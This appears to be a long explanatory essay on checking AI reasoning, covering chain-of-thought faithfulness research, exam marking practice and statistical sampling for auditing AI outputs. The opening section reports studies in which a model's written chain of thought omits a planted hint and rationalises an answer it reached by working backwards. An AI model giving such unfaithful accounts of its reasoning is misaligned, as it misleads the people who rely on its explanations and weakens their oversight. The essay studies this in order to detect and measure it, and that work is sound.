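In a 2025 paper, since revised, Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that a chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has verified it. Their most persuasive example comes from research that analysed a model's internal workings. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation arriving at 4, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would produce 4.

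Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to the earlier version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, where they argued that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any readable account must omit most of them. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may still describe reasoning the model used.

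Researchers ran the usual hint test on three small models and found, as in earlier work, that at least 80% of the reasoning chains influenced by the hint didn't mention it. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the model had been using text that counts as unfaithful under the hint test.

They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10% when it sees no hint. With the hint added but the original reasoning kept in place, the probability rises to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. With the hint removed but the reasoning swapped for a chain written under its influence, the probability is 25%, an indirect effect of 15 points. Those figures are invented, but the calculation is theirs:

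Direct effect = P(C | hint, original reasoning) − P(C | no hint, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = P(C | no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(C | no hint, original reasoning)

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The professor's opinion therefore influenced the written reasoning, which in turn influenced the answer.

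Zaman and Srivastava suspected that some chains omit the hint only because a single account has to be selective, so they sampled many chains for each question. With 16 chains, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in the question's data or formatting, sampling more chains barely raised the chance of a mention for the small models. The chance did increase for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model.

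They acknowledge limits to their evidence. Most of the models were small, and the AI judge used to identify chains that named the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it flagged named the hint, and it found only 31% of all the chains that did. They repeated two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same overall result.

The reply refutes the claim that a chain of thought is mere decoration if it leaves out a hint the model used. But it doesn't much help a doctor who reads the anaemia diagnosis and needs to know what led the model to it, because the referral letter could have had its full influence through the sentences about ferritin without being mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava would call those sentences incomplete, and Barez and colleagues would call them unfaithful, but in either case the doctor wouldn't learn from them that the letter had decided the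 diagnosis.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communicating with people and monitoring models, and that a model may need to write out the steps to solve hard problems. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and they recommend using several tests together. Barez and colleagues counted 217 papers that relied on chains of thought, which shows how common it is to assume the chains are faithful, but doesn't establish that the assumption was false in each paper.

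Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that doctors and judges rationalise too. They write that in critical fields, others can check people's stated reasons against documents and other direct evidence. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, which nobody may do at will with a judge's brain. This is a good reason to ask for more testing of models than of people, though the inspection methods remain resource-intensive and hard to apply to the largest models.

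### Reading the result of a test

In this table, a model passes the hint test if it acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. It passes the other tests if its answer changes in the expected way.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The model disclosed this influence here. It may omit others. | Readers cannot count on the text to reveal this kind of influence. The steps may still have affected the answer. |
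| Step removed | The model needed the text. The text may still defend an answer it had already chosen. | The model ignored the step, or supplied it again unaided. |
| Fact changed in the reasoning | The model used the written fact. | The model ignored the fact, or trusted the original document or image instead. |
| Fact changed in the input | The fact affects the conclusion, by whatever route. | The model didn't use the fact, misread it, or had another sufficient ground. |

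A single run is weak evidence for any of these. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, studied automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning on almost 15,000 chains and found that more than 80% of the detectors' instability came from random variation between runs. Combining four runs of a detector removed most of the problem. They also proved that if two models respond identically to every change a tester makes, no test based on those responses can show that only one of them uses its written steps, however many times it is run.

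A hospital could use the hint test to measure how much referral letters sway the anaemia system. Suppose it takes 200 past cases with confirmed causes other than iron deficiency and runs each with and without "probably iron deficiency" in the letter. The phrase changes the diagnosis to iron deficiency in 30 cases, and the explanation mentions the letter in 18 of them. The other 12 explanations omit it, so the hospital can't rely on explanations to reveal the letter's influence. The 30 wrong diagnoses are the more serious problem, and the hospital could respond by removing the referrer's opinion from the file before running the system.

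The lender facing a discrimination complaint can likewise test the decision without relying on the model's explanation. It could rerun 500 past applications with only the surname changed, and rerun the same 500 unchanged to measure random variation. If 40 recommendations change in the first set and 8 in the second, and most of the 40 go against the same group, the lender has strong evidence of a problem, however reasonable the explanation in each file. If the two sets show similar changes, surnames are probably not the cause, but the lender would still have to test postcodes and anything else that could stand in for ethnicity.

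## How human examiners judge reasoning from sampled work

Examiners have long had to judge people's reasoning without seeing how their minds work. They ask a candidate a few questions, read or listen to the steps, and infer how the candidate would handle other questions. Anyone who audits an AI system from a sample of its outputs makes a similar inference, and examiners have measured how often their own inferences are wrong.

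### Marks for method and marks for accuracy

A mark scheme is a set of written rules for which steps in an answer earn credit. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Foundation Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that pupils in England take at about 16, has several kinds of mark. Method marks reward a correct method that could lead to the right answer. Accuracy marks reward a correct result reached by a correct method. Follow-through marks reward correct working after an earlier mistake.

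In an invented question, a loan applicant earns £2,500 a month, pays £850 on existing debts and wants a loan that would add £300. How much must the monthly repayments fall to meet a limit of 40% of income? The right answer is £150, but one candidate answers £50.

| Candidate's working | What the mark is for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 850 + 300 | Method: adds the two repayments | Earned |
| = 1,050 | Accuracy: reaches £1,150 | Lost |
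| 40% of 2,500 = 1,000 | Method: works out the ceiling | Earned |
| 1,050 − 1,000 = 50 | Follow-through: subtracts the ceiling from the candidate's own total | Earned |

The candidate gets three marks out of four, whereas a marker who saw only "£50" would give none. Three is a fair estimate of how well the candidate would do on a similar question. But an applicant who followed the answer and cut repayments by £50 would still be paying 44% of income, and the lender would refuse again. Partial credit is therefore suitable for judging the candidate, but someone deciding whether to send this answer to an applicant also needs the result to be right.

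Markers penalise a wrong method more than a slip. On one question in AQA's paper, the correct working multiplies 6¼ by 20 and by 17.50, and a candidate who uses 6 instead of 6¼ gets only one of the three marks. But a candidate who miscopies a number from a question can keep every method mark and lose at most two accuracy marks.

Under the scheme, if a question doesn't ask for working, a correct answer normally earns full marks, and markers deduct marks only when it clearly came from incorrect working. A lucky answer can therefore score as well as a reasoned one. Markers are stricter about false statements. One question asked why a set of probabilities had to be wrong, and the answer was that they added up to 1.1 instead of 1. Markers ignored irrelevant remarks beside that reason, but gave no marks for "the sum of the probabilities is 0.11 not 1". A similar rule would be useful for AI outputs,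 which can be long enough to include the right reason among several wrong ones.

### Marking professional judgement

Law exams often describe a dispute and ask the candidate to advise one side. Candidates earn some credit for stating the rule and more for applying it to the facts. For the unpaid invoice, a weak answer might say only that a signed acknowledgement restarts the six-year limitation period. A better one would add that the debtor signed a letter admitting the debt on 14 June 2021, before the first period ran out, so the claimant has until 14 June 2027. If the letter's wording were ambiguous, two candidates could reach opposite conclusions and both score well, provided each argued from the wording. Markers then have to judge the quality of an argument, so they have more room to disagree than when they mark arithmetic.

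In medicine, a key-feature question scores only the critical decisions in a case. Suppose a 67-year-old man has iron-deficiency anaemia and the question asks what the doctor should do next. The mark might go to investigating the gut for bleeding, because cancer is a possible cause. A candidate who only prescribes iron would get no marks, however carefully they explained the dose. *A practical guide* (Farmer and Page, 2005) describes how a group of question writers chooses a clinical problem, defines its key features, and writes the questions and scoring key, so the group decides which steps matter before seeing any answers.

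The Medical Council of Canada introduced this format in its licensing exam in 1992 to replace patient management problems, which took candidates through a full scenario (*CDM Guidelines*, 2012). In *Assessing professional competence*, Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) explain that the older format broke problem-solving into isolated steps, and that its scores did not distinguish experts from less experienced doctors well. They also cite research in which examiners' overall ratings reflected expertise better than detailed checklists did. Marking more steps can therefore make a judgement worse, perhaps because experts leave out steps that beginners need.

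Canada has since dropped key-feature questions from this exam. The Medical Council of Canada announced in its *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024) that from April 2025 the exam would consist of 230 multiple-choice questions and the appointment would take 6.5 hours instead of nine. The council said it aimed to improve delivery and the candidates' experience, so the change is not evidence that the key-feature questions measured decisions badly.

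Other exams let examiners watch the candidate work. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a task at each. The UK physicians' clinical examination (PACES) has a similar design. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe five 20-minute stations at which candidates examined patients, took a medical history and handled a conversation about ethics. Two examiners watched at each station and marked the candidate without conferring.

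In an oral examination, the examiner can ask students to explain their reasoning. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) suggests asking mathematics students where a proof uses a particular assumption and what fails without it. An examiner testing a trainee lawyer on the unpaid invoice could ask what would change if the contract were a deed, which someone who has only memorised the answer will struggle to explain.

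The examiner has to avoid supplying the answer. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, wrote a mark scheme for typed exam conversations that gives full credit for a point the student makes unprompted or after a general prompt, and partial credit if it takes a specific question to draw it out. They also report that one instructor spent 20 hours giving spoken exams to 40 students.

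Chart-stimulated recall starts from work the doctor has already done. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) describes it as a case-based interview used in medical education and professional certification. The examiner picks a patient's chart and asks about its key elements, such as why the doctor ordered ferritin, what other causes they considered, and what they would have done if the result had been normal. A trained evaluator then rates the doctor's reasoning from both the interview and the chart, according to *Defining the effect and mediators of two knowledge translation strategies*, which traces the method to McMaster University in Canada.

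Doctors may reconstruct their reasons months later, much as a language model may write its reasons after settling on an answer. The chart limits how far doctors can do this. If a doctor claims to have considered bleeding but the chart records no question or test about it, the examiner can ask why. Having the examiner choose the chart also helps, since most doctors would choose a case they had handled well.

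### Why one case is a poor guide to the next

A doctor who deals with anaemia well may deal with chest pain badly. Medical educators call this case specificity, meaning that performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) found signs of it in a 1992 medical examination with morning and afternoon sessions. Agreement between examiners was acceptable, but the coefficient for how well scores carried over from one session to the other was only 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Turnbull and colleagues attributed this to the different content of the sessions. Better examiners could not have made the scores carry over well, because the candidates performed unevenly.

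The unevenness also appears within a single case. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian key-feature exams with about 35 cases each, taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80% of the error came from uneven performance on different questions about the same case. For example, a student might make the right diagnosis but choose the wrong treatment. For a fixed amount of exam time, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores.

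Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask how much of the variation in a candidate's scores from case to case reflects real differences in skill. Clinical skill is hard to measure, so scores would vary even if skill didn't. Asking more questions averages out both the real variation and the measurement error, so in practice the examiner's remedy is the same either way.

### How many cases it takes

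Reliability is how far a result would repeat with other questions or other markers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth note that examiners often treat 0.80 as the minimum, and want more for a licensing exam. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R of a test with *k* cases from the reliability *r* of one case:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To derive the formula, suppose scores on a single case have a variance of 1, of which a share *r* reflects the candidates' general competence and the rest, 1 − *r*, is luck with that case. When the examiner adds up the scores on *k* cases, competence pushes all of a candidate's scores in the same direction, so its variance grows to k²r. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the variance from luck grows only to k(1 − r). The share due to competence is k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)), which simplifies to the formula.

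If one case has a reliability of 0.15, the number needed for 0.8 is:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.8 × 0.85) / (0.15 × 0.2) ≈ 22.7

The examiner therefore needs 23 cases.

| Cases | Reliability |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 23 | 0.80 |
| 51 | 0.90 |

The first few cases add the most, and raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes another 28 cases. The formula assumes that the cases are comparable and that luck on one is independent of luck on the next. If a strict examiner marks all 23 of one candidate's cases and a lenient examiner marks all 23 of another's, adding more cases marked the same way won't cancel out the difference between the examiners. The formula measures how reliably the cases distinguish between candidates, so estimating how many of a system's outputs contain errors takes a different calculation.

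Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth compiled published reliabilities for several test formats and reported them by testing time. In the "long case", the candidate assesses a real patient without the examiner watching, and the examiner then questions them about the patient. In the short observed encounter, the examiner watches the assessment before asking questions.

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
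|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Key-feature cases, written answers | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Oral examination | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Long case | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short observed encounter | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Most of the figures follow the Spearman-Brown formula closely. For example, given a reliability of 0.32 for one hour of key-feature cases, the formula predicts 0.79 for eight hours. The four-hour figure of 0.93 for multiple choice is probably a misprint, because the formula gives 0.87 and the eight-hour figure is also 0.93.

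Each row of the table comes from a single study and the designs differed, so the table does not rank the formats. Still, none of them reached a reliability of 0.80 in an hour, and the oral examination was about as reliable as the much more standardised OSCE over the same time. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that reliability depends much more on sampling enough cases and examiners than on standardising the questions.

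Reliability varies widely even within one exam format. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* gives a range of 0.4 to 0.85 for OSCEs, with most between 0.5 and 0.6. One three-hour exam for surgical trainees exceeded 0.8 by using 38 stations, but that left four and a half minutes for each. When time is limited, adding stations shortens each one, and at some point a station becomes too short to reveal any reasoning.

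### How far examiners disagree

A candidate's mark also depends on the examiner. Medical examiners call their strict colleagues hawks and their lenient ones doves. McManus and colleagues measured this difference in PACES by analysing 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. Because two examiners always watched the same performance, any consistent gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. The researchers could also compare two examiners who had never marked together if both had marked with the same third examiner.

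Their model treats each mark as the outcome of four quantities:

log(P / (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E

Here P is the chance of getting a given mark rather than the one below it, C is the candidate's ability, T is the difficulty of the station, M is how hard that mark is to get, and E is the examiner's strictness. Examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33 on this scale. A candidate with an even chance of a pass rather than a fail from an average examiner would therefore have a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation stricter, and a 58% chance with an examiner one standard deviation more lenient.

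Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between examiners for 12%, and differences between stations for 1%. Correcting for examiners' strictness would have changed the result for 419 candidates (4.1%). Of these, 263 who failed would have passed, and 156 who passed would have failed. The model leaves out disagreement that arises when an examiner is strict only at certain stations or with certain candidates.

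The follow-up study, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, points out that examiners' strictness had a small effect on results partly because each candidate met ten examiners. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a much larger effect in an OSCE on communication skills, where examiners' strictness explained 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability only 10.3%.

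Exam boards in England have far more data. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira), written for the exams regulator Ofqual, analysed about 16.4 million pairs of marks from summer 2017. It compared ordinary markers' marks mainly with "definitive" marks senior examiners had set for the same answers, and calculated the chance that a candidate would get the definitive grade. The table shows the average chance for a single exam paper in some of the subjects.

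| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---:|
| Mathematics | 88% |
| Chemistry | 86% |
| Biology | 79% |
| Psychology | 64% |
| Economics | 58% |
| History | 51% |
| English language and literature | 45% |

A full qualification usually combines several papers, so the markers' errors partly cancel. For full qualifications, the median chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 52% in English language and literature to 96% in mathematics. In every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one grade of the definitive one was above 95%.

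Two markers can give an essay different marks for good reasons, but the boards record only one mark as definitive, so these figures do not mean that nearly half of English candidates got a wrong grade. The figures also depend on how close together the grade boundaries are. Suppose a grade runs from 40 to 48 marks and markers' scores vary around the definitive mark with a standard deviation of 3. Although the markers are equally consistent in both cases, a script with a definitive mark of 44 keeps its grade about 82% of the time, and one with a definitive mark of 41 only about 62% of the time.

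Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published consistency figures for whole qualifications only once, in November 2018. According to *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, Ofqual measures consistency every year but has said that publishing the figures might compromise its checks on live marking. The public therefore can't tell from these measures whether marking in, say, history has improved since 2018.

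### Training, double marking and moderation

A shared mark scheme doesn't guarantee agreement. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people graded computing students' work with the same scheme, and their reliability was near zero. Markers also need to practise applying the scheme together. Before live marking, AQA's markers each study real scripts, then meet to agree how to treat answers the scheme doesn't cover. If more such answers turn up later, they refer them to the lead examiner.

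Training examiners and clarifying scoring rules can both make marking more consistent. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, a systematic review, reports that agreement between oral examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* describes a pilot exam on diagnosing cerebral palsy in which two scorers agreed on 88.3% of marks at first and 95.2% after the researchers refined the scoring key.

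Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that exam boards require each marker to mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting. During on-screen marking, most boards include "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked, and markers can't tell which answers are seeds. A marker whose marks are too far from the senior examiners' may have to stop and retrain, and the board may correct their earlier marking.

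Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers, according to Rhead and colleagues, who also describe how this check can mislead. If the senior examiners choose only answers that are easy to mark, all the markers look consistent. A marker may also remember a seed they have seen before. And when most markers agree on a mark that differs from the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong.

In blind double marking, two people mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. Some boards use the higher mark unless the two differ by more than a set amount, and others use the more senior examiner's mark. If the board averages the marks instead, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that a reliability of 0.60 with one marker rises to 0.75 with two and 0.82 with three, provided the markers' errors are independent.

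A second marker doubles the marking but does nothing about case specificity. An examiner with time for 20 markings will usually learn more about a candidate from 20 cases with different markers than from ten cases marked twice. Marking a few cases twice is still worthwhile, because it shows how much the markers disagree. If they differ mainly in strictness, McManus and colleagues suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones, which they think is easier to justify than adjusting candidates' marks afterwards.

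Moderation means checking one marker's work by re-marking a sample of it. When teachers mark their own students' coursework, the exam board re-marks some of it and adjusts the marks if the teacher was too strict or too generous. Suppose a teacher has marked 80 projects and the board re-marks ten. If the teacher's marks are all 4 to 6 too high, with an average of 5, subtracting 5 from every project's mark leaves each one within a mark of the correct score.

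Inconsistent marking is a worse problem, and the average can hide it. Suppose another teacher's ten marks are also 5 too high on average, but range from 15 too high to 8 too low. Taking 5 off each mark would leave one project 10 marks too high and another 13 too low. No adjustment can correct marking this inconsistent, so someone else would have to mark all 80 projects again.

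## Deciding how many AI outputs and steps to check

Suppose a law firm's language model writes 2,000 memos on time limits in a quarter. The firm can't afford to have a lawyer redo them all, but a lawyer can redo a random sample and conclude, with a known risk of error, that the share of flawed memos is below a chosen threshold. The firm can't use the examiners' reliability formula to work out how large that sample should be.

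### Population, flaw and tolerable error rate

The population is every output that the conclusion will cover, such as all the time-limit memos from July to September. The reviewer should draw the sample from the system's log of requests. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If a lawyer deleted an obviously bad memo, it would be missing from the folder of finished memos but still listed in the log.

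The reviewer must also define what counts as a flaw. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (FRC, 2009), the UK edition of the international standard, auditors need a definition clear enough to count all the relevant errors and nothing else. For the memos, a flaw could be any wrong or unsupported step that the conclusion depends on, even if the conclusion happens to be right. This definition would exclude errors such as a misspelt street name.

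The tolerable error rate is the highest share of flawed outputs the reviewer will accept from the system. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when auditors rely heavily on a control and do no other tests of it, and 10% or more when they have other evidence. At a 5% error rate, 100 of the 2,000 memos could give a client bad advice about whether they can still sue.

The reviewer should sample live work after the system has produced it, so that nobody can take extra care over the memos due for checking. A random number generator can pick the memos from the whole quarter, and the firm should keep the generator's starting number so that someone else can repeat the draw. If the record of a chosen memo is missing, the reviewer would normally count the memo as flawed under auditors' rules, so that a firm can't improve its results by losing files.

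### The sample size when no flaws appear

If 5% of the memos are flawed, a memo drawn at random has a 95% chance of being sound, and *n* memos have a chance of 0.95ⁿ of all being sound. The reviewer wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the flaw rate *p* is as high as the tolerable rate, so sets this chance at 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a tolerable rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the reviewer needs 59 memos. For 1%, the reviewer needs 299. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation. The 95% confidence means that the procedure would pass a system at or above the tolerable rate no more than 5% of the time.

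*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies the same calculation to a proposed kind of audit, in which independent auditors would question AI companies' researchers about work that AI did for them, to see whether the researchers understand it. If 5% of projects would fail such an audit, 14 random audits have an even chance of finding at least one failure, 45 have a 90% chance, and 90 have a 99% chance.

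*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) compares AI agents on a set of tasks and saves time by inferring some results without running the full task. It uses spot checks to find wrong inferences. When 2% of the inferences were wrong, 150 checks found at least one error 94% of the time, close to the 95% the formula predicts.

The number of outputs to check barely depends on the total unless that total is small. If 5% of a firm's memos are flawed, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed memo, whether the firm has 2,000 memos or 200,000. If it had only 100, a sample of 45 would be enough.

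Measuring the flaw rate precisely takes much more work than showing that it is below a limit. *Cer-Eval* (2025), a framework for testing language models, treats these as separate goals. Estimating a rate near 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,825 memos by the usual formula, n = 1.96²p(1 − p)/e², with p = 0.05 and e = 0.01.

### Allowing for a flaw

A rule that permits no flaws will reject many good systems. If only 1% of the memos are flawed, 59 of them will all be sound just 55% of the time. The reviewer can allow one flaw by adding the chance of finding exactly one:

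(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At a tolerable rate of 5%, this raises the sample from 59 to 93.

| Flaws allowed | Outputs needed for a 5% tolerable rate | Outputs needed for a 1% tolerable rate | Chance that a system with 1% flawed passes the 5% test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The PCAOB gives a similar example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. Auditors who find no deviations in 60 items may accept the result, but if they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. The example does not cover a single deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain one or no deviations about 19% of the time, so a reviewer who wants 95% confidence should not accept a sample with one deviation.

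The reviewer has to choose a row of the table before starting, because switching rows partway gives the system a second way to pass. Suppose a reviewer plans to read 59 memos, finds one flaw and carries on to 93, hoping to find no more. If 5% of the system's memos are flawed, allowing this switch raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that let a reviewer look at the results after every output and stop at any point. In the simplest method, the reviewer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each output. If the tolerable rate of flawed outputs is 5% and the hoped-for rate is 1%, each sound output multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each flawed one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 5% or more, the score does not grow on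 average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The reviewer can therefore accept the system once the score reaches 20.

This requires checking 73 outputs if all are sound, and 40 more for each flaw. With no flaws, the reviewer reads 14 more outputs than under the fixed plan, but does not have to start again after finding a flaw.

### Reading only some of the steps

A reviewer short of time might read only some of the steps in each output. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling: the reviewer draws outputs, then draws steps within them. If *c* is the chance of catching the flaw in a flawed output, the formula becomes:

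n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pc)

Suppose each memo has ten steps and a flawed memo has one bad step. A reviewer who reads three random steps in each will catch only 30% of the flawed memos, so at a tolerable rate of 5% the required sample rises from 59 memos to 199.

| What the reviewer reads | Flawed outputs caught | Outputs needed | Steps read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten steps | 100% | 59 | 590 |
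| Three steps at random | 30% | 199 | 597 |
| The three load-bearing steps | 100% | 59 | 177 |
| Three steps from a list that misses a fifth of the flaws | 80% | 74 | 222 |

Reading three random steps per memo doesn't reduce the amount of reading, because 199 memos at three steps each come to 597 steps, while 59 memos read in full come to 590. It also means opening 199 client files instead of 59. The larger sample does cover more kinds of question, which is useful because performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next.

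Reading only the steps that the conclusion depends on cuts the work by 70%, provided that the reviewer identifies those steps correctly and counts only errors in them as flaws. The reviewer should list the steps to check before seeing the memos. For a time limit, the list might contain the governing rule, the start date and anything that suspends or restarts the period. A fixed list also helps the reviewer notice missing steps, which a random draw would not reveal because it can only pick steps that the memo contains. Reading ten of the 59 memos in full would help show whether the list leaves something out.

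Assuming one bad step in ten may be too pessimistic about the chance of finding an error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three leading models of the time. The mathematicians judged 42% of the steps wrong, partly because they also failed every step that built on an earlier mistake. If four steps in ten are wrong, three steps picked at random will include at least one wrong step 83% of the time, so checking 71 outputs is enough.

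But a reader may not recognise a step that builds on a mistake, such as a deadline correctly calculated from the wrong start date. A reviewer who won't trace each step back to its source should keep assuming one bad step.

Mistakes in these solutions tended to appear after the first few steps, so a reviewer who read only the opening would miss many of them. The share of incorrect steps is also a poor guide to the share of flawed outputs. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

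Reviewers also miss flaws in steps they do read, which auditors call non-sampling risk. A reviewer who reads every step but misses one flaw in five catches 80% of flaws, the same rate as with the incomplete list, and needs to check 74 outputs. If an AI system reads the steps, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a test that accounts for the system's measured error rates.

Software can check some steps by running them again. *CascadeLedger* (2026) audits cascades, in which one language model can pass a task to another. Checking the stored records alone found 67% of the faults the researchers planted. Rerunning parts of the process from an average of 1.4 sampled decision points per run raised this to 98%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

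### High stakes, rare groups and new versions

For some outputs, no sampling risk is acceptable. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine all such items and sample only from the rest. The law firm might have a lawyer redo every memo on a claim that is worth more than £1 million or has a deadline less than a month away.

Rare groups need their own samples. If 2% of the memos concern deeds, a random sample of 59 will contain about one on average, and 30% of such samples will contain none. Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. Zhou and colleagues audited a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

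Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each group is a stratum. The FRC tells auditors to apply a stratum's result only to that stratum, so a firm that wants to show a flaw rate below 5% for deeds needs 59 memos about deeds. To get an overall rate, the reviewer weights each stratum by its share of the population. Suppose a lender refuses 9,500 personal loans and 500 business loans, and the reviewer checks 100 refusals of each type and finds flaws in one personal and ten business refusals. Pooling the samples gives 11 out of 200, or 5.5%. The weighted estimate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, although the 10% rate still matters to the business applicants.

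An AI judge can help decide which outputs people should check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judges' scores to send people mainly the outputs whose human labels are hardest to predict. Every output keeps some chance of selection, and the calculation corrects for the uneven chances by counting a checked output that had a one-in-ten chance as ten outputs. In a test on people's votes between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within a range ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method.

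A reviewer who targets likely failures can't estimate the overall failure rate unless each output's chance of being selected is known. Zhou and colleagues add that a targeted search can prove that a system fails for some group, but a system that passes may still fail for a group the reviewer didn't examine.

Outputs from a new model version form a new population, so the reviewer should draw a fresh sample from the version's first weeks of live work. Before the switch, the firm can compare the two versions on stored inputs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that comparing one old answer with one new one isn't enough, because a model's answers vary by chance. Their test samples many answers and checks whether they differ in meaning by more than this normal variation. Someone still has to judge whether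 any change it detects has made the answers worse.

### How radiologists check each other's work

Radiologists already sample reports written by their colleagues. The American College of Radiology gives accredited sites two options. In scored peer review, a second doctor reads randomly selected scans that represent each radiologist's practice, and the site compiles statistics for each doctor. In peer learning, staff collect instructive cases from routine work, conferences and incident reports, and keep the discussions out of individual performance reviews.

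In ACR's *RADPEER* scoring programme, much of the checking happens during ordinary work. A radiologist reading a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier images, and can score the earlier report at the same time. This adds little work, but it covers only patients who come back for another scan, and the reviewer can see what the first radiologist wrote.

*Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* describes a large practice that assigned such cases at random. Its 66 radiologists reviewed 29,044 of 31,293 assigned cases and disagreed with the earlier report in 0.69% of them. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check 433 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. The other 2,249 cases went unreviewed, and counting them all as flawed would raise the rate to 7.8%. That assumption would be unfair if the reviewers were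 simply busy, but it shows how much the rate can depend on missing reviews.

The low rate may also mean that colleagues grade each other leniently. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports that Itri and colleagues put discrepancy rates in imaging at 3% to 37% and blame RADPEER's missed errors on its lack of blinding, poor reviewer agreement and random sampling. The first two criticisms also apply to AI audits. The third is right if the aim is to find as many errors as possible, but a targeted search cannot replace a random sample for estimating how common errors are.

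Outside reviewers may be less lenient than colleagues. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013) describes a programme in which academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 random cases for each of 42 radiologists. If all 300 of a radiologist's cases were sound, that radiologist's error rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. With 200 sound cases, it would be below about 1.5%.

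### Rare disasters, clustered errors and later changes

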